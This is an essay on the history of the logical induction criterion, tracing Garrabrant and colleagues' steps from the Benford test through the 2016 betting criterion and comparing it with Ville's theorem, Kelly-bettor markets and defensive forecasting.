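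| One algorithm for both goals | About May 2015 | Choice | Good for the goal, memory for the motive |
| Inductive coherence | July to autumn 2015 | Choice, then an existing tool | Good: dated posts |
| Sleeping experts | November 2015 | Existing tool | Memory of a seminar talk |
| Taylor's lemma | January 2016 | Existing tool, at hand by chance | Memory, plus the paper that grew out of it |
| The betting criterion | February 2016 | Insight, after ten months on one goal | Memory only |
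| Continuous traders | The same day | Existing tool | Memory, plus a 2015 paper on reflective oracles |
| Most other properties follow | February to September 2016 | Open to dispute | Proofs of the properties, memory for how early they appeared |

### Choices that paid off

Before the Benford test, Garrabrant and Demski had no good way to tell whether a proposal was on the right track. They had spent months trying to prove that a certain process converges to a certain distribution, but a proof wouldn't have shown that anyone should want that distribution. The test gave them a question with a numerical answer, so they could see that everything they tried in the next six months failed. Garrabrant recalls that he was thinking about pseudorandom sentences in general and used first digits only to make the problem concrete. Having the general problem in mind probably kept him from settling for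 a program that passes by answering 30.1% to everything.

They had dropped the earlier proposal because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. Giving up months of work over one flaw takes some discipline, though it helped that Demski already had a better proposal. They had no rule for deciding that the flaw was fatal. Bayesian updating has a similar flaw, and Demski went on looking for ways to tolerate it. They could also have checked sooner, since a small example is enough to expose the flaw, and looking for one before attempting the convergence proof would have saved work.

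I think the decision to require one algorithm for both goals is the most instructive of these choices. In the spring of 2015, Garrabrant had an algorithm that got frequencies right and knew of another, the Demski prior, that converged to coherent beliefs. He could have written up the results, but he set out to do both with one algorithm, partly because he hoped this would force him to use "something less hacky".

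Adding a second goal should help expose a contrived solution, because such a solution usually fits only the test it was built for. Garrabrant's first algorithm stopped counting at the first sentence it couldn't settle. This rule was one of the most artificial parts of his solution to the first goal, and it later seemed to be one of the obstacles to the second, coherence.

But the demand could easily have failed. Computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity are each reasonable, but no reasoner can have all three. For all anyone knew in 2015, passing the Benford test and having a coherent limit might have been incompatible too. Or someone might have found an algorithm that did both by switching between two unrelated methods, which would have been no less contrived. The intermediate results were little help in predicting the outcome, and even Soares was not much impressed by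 the two papers from this period.

Inductive coherence was a deliberate step, but it may have contributed little. Garrabrant defined it to help combine the goals, and he describes it as his first noticeable progress towards doing so. Logical inductors are inductively coherent, but the idea of February 2016 concerns gamblers, and the earlier work closest to it is the sleeping-experts algorithm, which came from the work on frequencies. Inductive coherence may have helped him see what the combined condition would have to imply, though he doesn't claim this.

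### Accidents and colleagues

Garrabrant writes that he "got very lucky" in December 2013. He thought Demski was just another smart person at his local meetup for readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, but then found that Demski was almost the only other person attempting the same thing.

I think this was less of a coincidence than it felt. In the same month, participants in a MIRI workshop were looking for the best prior over mathematical statements, and Hahn, reporting on the workshop, treats Demski's as the most satisfactory one available. Garrabrant didn't know the people working on these closely related problems because he hadn't contacted MIRI, which he explains with "because I was dumb". If he had, he would probably have come across Demski's work fairly soon. He was also more likely to find someone with this interest at a meetup for readers of that forum than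 in most other places. The accident clearly did give him a collaborator nearby. In April 2014 the two of them started the first of the local groups known as MIRIx, and that group spent the following winter on the Benford test.

Garrabrant came to work for MIRI more haphazardly. In March 2015 he had an algorithm that passed the test, but he expected writing it up to be a chore, so he asked to do it at MIRI as a summer job. MIRI made him a contractor. At a workshop that May, the organizers reserved time for writing blog posts, and he began to rely on posting to stay motivated. Around then he noticed that his algorithm didn't obviously converge even on a single sentence, which led to the goal of combining the two properties. Going back over an ugly algorithm to explain it is a likely way to find such a problem, though he doesn't claim that writing led him to it. Without the chore, he might have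 left the algorithm alone.

Within about a month, Taylor supplied two missing pieces, first her lemma for the stronger Benford test and then the continuity rule, which she took from her work on reflective oracles.

Chance probably doesn't fully explain why the same colleague had the right tool twice. Reflective oracles answer queries that programs may make about themselves, and a reasoner that prices every sentence has to price sentences about its own prices. MIRI had hired people to work on several problems of this kind at once, so a method developed for one was fairly likely to suit another. It was mostly luck that Garrabrant had joined them by then.

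### The properties that came for free

Garrabrant's goals correspond to two items on the later list of seventeen: coherence in the limit and learning statistical patterns. The criterion that combined them also implied eight others. According to his account, the first construction that met both goals already had basically all the properties in the final paper, and the next six months went into cleaning up the theory.

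If he remembers this correctly, the team did not try many criteria and keep whichever scored best on the list. The remaining explanations are that the team was lucky or that the criterion comes close to capturing what good reasoning about mathematics is, in which case we would expect good properties to follow from it.

Probability theory offers a third, less dramatic explanation. To test a forecaster statistically, we ordinarily choose in advance an outcome that would be very improbable if her forecasts were right, and reject the forecasts if it occurs. Vovk and colleagues recall Jean Ville's theorem that every such test has a corresponding gambler. If the test has less than a one in a thousand chance of rejecting correct forecasts, the gambler starts with $1, never goes into debt, and ends up with more than $1,000 whenever the test rejects the forecasts. So if no gambler can get rich, the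 forecasts pass every test.

Ville's theorem assumes that all bets are eventually settled and puts no limit on the gambler's computing power, so it proves nothing about logical inductors, but it does make their many properties less surprising. A condition that holds against every efficient trader rules out every mistake that such a trader can profit from without risking unlimited losses, and most of the properties are the absence of such a mistake.

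The eight properties are not eight independent confirmations of the criterion. Introspection, for example, is largely predicting what a certain program outputs, so a reasoner who learns patterns in the behavior of programs will learn patterns in her own. But the criterion also delivered non-dogmatism, which neither goal required. A reasoner with a coherent limit could pass the Benford test and still give probability 0 to some independent sentence.

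A rough check shows no sign that the list was chosen to flatter the criterion, though the researchers probably collected some of the items after they knew what they could prove. Thirteen items remain after excluding computability, the two original goals, and inexploitability, which is the criterion itself. Recent work had already put forward eight of these by the end of 2015, and the criterion satisfies five of those eight. It satisfies three of the other five. If the team had chosen the later items to make the result look good, the criterion should have satisfied a much larger share of them than of the first eight. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

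Another small piece of evidence is how easily the idea extended to new settings. In January 2017, four months after the paper came out, Kosoy (2017) argued in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* that the principles of logical induction apply far beyond logical sentences and theories. An idea that worked only because of some accident in the original setup would probably not have generalized so soon.

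The strongest sign that someone has found the right concept is usually that others reach it by a different route. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. No one has independently reached the logical induction criterion in this way so far, since Kosoy's version starts from it. The criterion also permits things that hardly anyone would call good reasoning, such as 10¹⁰⁰ days of nonsense. I therefore consider it a very broad test of long-run beliefs, which explains why so much follows from it, but it remains an open question whether it captures good reasoning in general.

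Given the criterion, the other properties don't look like luck. It was lucky that a criterion covering both goals existed and was simple enough to find. Christiano and colleagues have been looking for something comparable for heuristic arguments since 2022, so far without success.

### The order of events and the order of the paper

*Logical Induction* presents its seventeen desiderata, then the criterion, then the algorithm and the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues name only computability and inexploitability as design goals. A reader would naturally conclude that they surveyed the list, picked inexploitability as the most promising, and found that it implied most of the rest.

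In Garrabrant's own account, the order is nearly reversed. He was looking for coherence in the limit and the learning of statistical patterns, both of which the paper derives, and he found inexploitability, which the paper starts from. He doesn't mention a list of desiderata.

The two versions don't contradict each other. Mathematicians usually present results in the order that makes the proofs clearest, and the paper introduces its list of desiderata as historical context. But it omits most of the search, including the abandoned proposal and the months of failed attempts. It cites the work on the Benford test and on delayed feedback in two references under the fourth desideratum, as examples of how one might state it formally, and inductive coherence in one reference under the third. Anyone copying the method from the paper would start by compiling a long list, which is probably not what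 produced the result.

The impossibility theorems may have mattered more than Garrabrant's account suggests. He never mentions Gaifman inductivity, but Demski and Sawin had written up the main theorem against it in 2013, before the collaboration began. The group could therefore have known from the start not to aim for it, which might explain why it is missing from his history of what they tried.

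### Where the betting came from

One reader asked Garrabrant how much the Dutch book theorems had led him to think of markets, and called this the most "non sequitur" part of the story. The only direct reply was "I predict somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important." People don't usually predict what influenced them, so this sounds like a bystander's guess and should not count as Garrabrant's testimony.

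The guess was probably right, though. In the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others "a key inspiration" for the criterion. Garrabrant also thought of the condition on gamblers first, and he and Taylor showed how to satisfy it later the same day. This order suggests that they didn't start with an algorithm and then use betting as a convenient way to describe it.

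A paper that the team cites also offered a shorter route from his earlier work to markets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which every bettor follows the Kelly rule, sizing each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. It proves that the market price is then the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

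Suppose two bettors have $50 each. One thinks an event has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, so the price is 50 cents. The Kelly rule tells each to stake $30, and if the event happens, the first ends up with $80 and the second with $20. If they hold the same beliefs about the next event, its price will be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for someone who starts out undecided between the two bettors and then sees the event happen. In general, a bettor's wealth changes by the factor

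(the bettor's probability for what happened) / (the market's probability for it).

The sleeping-experts algorithm of November 2015 also uses this formula to adjust its weights. An expert who sleeps corresponds to a bettor who stays out of the market. Garrabrant had noticed that an expert could also defer to the overall average instead of sleeping, and Beygelzimer and colleagues describe bettors who defer to the market to any chosen degree by mixing their own belief with the market price. So three months before the discovery, he was already using what amounts to a betting market, whether or not he thought of it that way. This makes the step to gamblers look much less like a non sequitur. He doesn't describe the connection, and the team reports only a "heavy resemblance" to the 2012 paper, so it's unclear when they read it.

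With a hundred bettors of equal wealth, the 2012 market is guaranteed to give any whole sequence of outcomes at least a hundredth of the probability that the best bettor gives it, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But each market concerns a single event, which everyone sees settled before the next market opens. The bettors can't trade on relations between events, as a logical inductor requires, so two markets can give different prices to logically equivalent claims. The model also has no way to value a bet that may never pay off, which a logical inductor needs too.

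### Defensive forecasting, eleven years earlier

The closest precursor is defensive forecasting, a procedure for turning a desired property of forecasts into a method for producing them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer first posted their paper on it in September 2004, according to their project's list of *Working Papers*.

The recipe starts from a law of probability, such as that forecasts should match the long-run frequency of events. The next step is to find a gambler who gets rich if the law fails. One such gambler starts with $1 and, in every round, buys a tenth of a share for each dollar he has. If the forecast is always 50% and the event always happens, his money grows by 5% a round, and he has more than $131 after a hundred rounds. A similar gambler sells shares and profits when forecasts are too high. The last step is to combine the two gamblers and choose forecasts that keep the combined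 gambler from gaining. This is possible as long as his bets vary continuously with the forecast, and the forecasts then obey the law whatever happens. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory can be turned into a continuous gambler.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of foreseeing the future. For a single event, Perdomo and Recht repeatedly halve the interval containing the forecast at which the gambler stops betting, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. MarketMaker can't rely on this shortcut, because when it prices several sentences, the order for one can depend on the price of another.

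Much of what the 2016 team needed was thus already in print. In *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, Shafer (2007) describes betting strategies that make a player rich if a theorem's prediction fails, without risking bankruptcy, which is close to the definition of exploitation. He also describes combining these strategies into one, as TradingFirm does, and playing against it.

Even Taylor's analogy had a counterpart in defensive forecasting. In one version, gamblers must bet continuously. In another, they may switch abruptly from buying to selling, but the forecaster may randomize. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derived the second version from the first by blurring the gambler's moves, and showed that a tiny amount of randomness is enough. Reflective oracles randomize at a threshold and traders in the 2016 paper must trade continuously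 across it, so randomization and continuity are related in much the same way there.

Garrabrant's group also seems to have repeated a development from the history of probability. Richard von Mises defined a random sequence as one where no rule for selecting part of it changes the frequencies. Ville replaced the selection rules with gamblers, who can detect more kinds of failures of randomness, and Vovk and colleagues count this as the main advantage of the gambling approach. Garrabrant's group similarly moved from the Benford test, whose irreducible patterns are defined by selection, to the 2016 criterion, which is defined by gambling. Someone who knew why Ville switched to gamblers might have tried them much sooner.

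But defensive forecasting would not have been enough. The gambler in the example above sizes each bet by his current wealth, which he can't know while a thousand earlier bets are still unsettled. Logical induction needed Budgeter to handle unsettled bets.

The theory also assumes that the forecaster knows which outcomes are possible. Later versions allow many outcomes at once, but always from a fixed set. A reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics doesn't know which sentences can be true together, and finding out is a large part of her task.

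### Would someone else have found it?

It seems very likely that the mathematical core of the construction would have been found anyway. The theorem that a forecaster can always neutralize a continuous gambler is essentially due to Leonid Levin, who stated it in other terms in 1976. Vovk notes that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, and also Takemura and his colleagues, later rediscovered it. Garrabrant and Taylor's argument of February 2016 appears to be another rediscovery, since their paper traces the continuity rule to reflective oracles and cites Levin only for other work.

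Applying defensive forecasting to mathematics was evidently less obvious. For more than eleven years after September 2004, nobody seems to have used it to assign probabilities to unproved theorems. People interested in logical uncertainty apparently didn't know about the technique, and those who did were interested in statistics and machine learning instead. It is still not widely known, and Perdomo and Recht called it "underappreciated" in 2025.

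This counts somewhat against the method. Looking for a solved problem with the same structure is a standard research technique, and a thorough search for work on forecasting against gamblers could have saved the group several months. The search would have been hard, because a paper about binary labels has no obvious connection with the digits of pi. Before the Benford test gave the problem the form of a series of predictions, the group could hardly have known to look there.

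Garrabrant and Taylor also had an advantage over the earlier forecasters, because they had spent January 2016 working on feedback that arrives with unlimited delay, a problem defensive forecasting leaves out. Their algorithm EvOp counts only one prediction per unsettled coin, and the patient trader that enforces correct frequencies in the final theory is restricted in much the same way. EvOp's methods had not helped with inductive coherence, but Garrabrant and Taylor may well have learned from the work which betting strategies a forecaster has to guard against.

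I suspect somebody would eventually have reached a similar criterion, most likely a person who already knew game-theoretic probability and became curious about mathematical conjectures. I see no good way to estimate how long that would have taken. Later work in that tradition came closer. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023), which is about beliefs that change over time, starts from the observation that merely forbidding Dutch books across different times doesn't restrict how forecasts at those times relate to each other. It proposes a stronger betting test that doesn't require beliefs to change by Bayes' theorem. A logical inductor's prices must also pass a betting test and needn't follow Bayes' theorem from day to day, but the 2023 test is stated in terms of observable events, and the 2016 criterion in terms of sentences that may never be proved or refuted.
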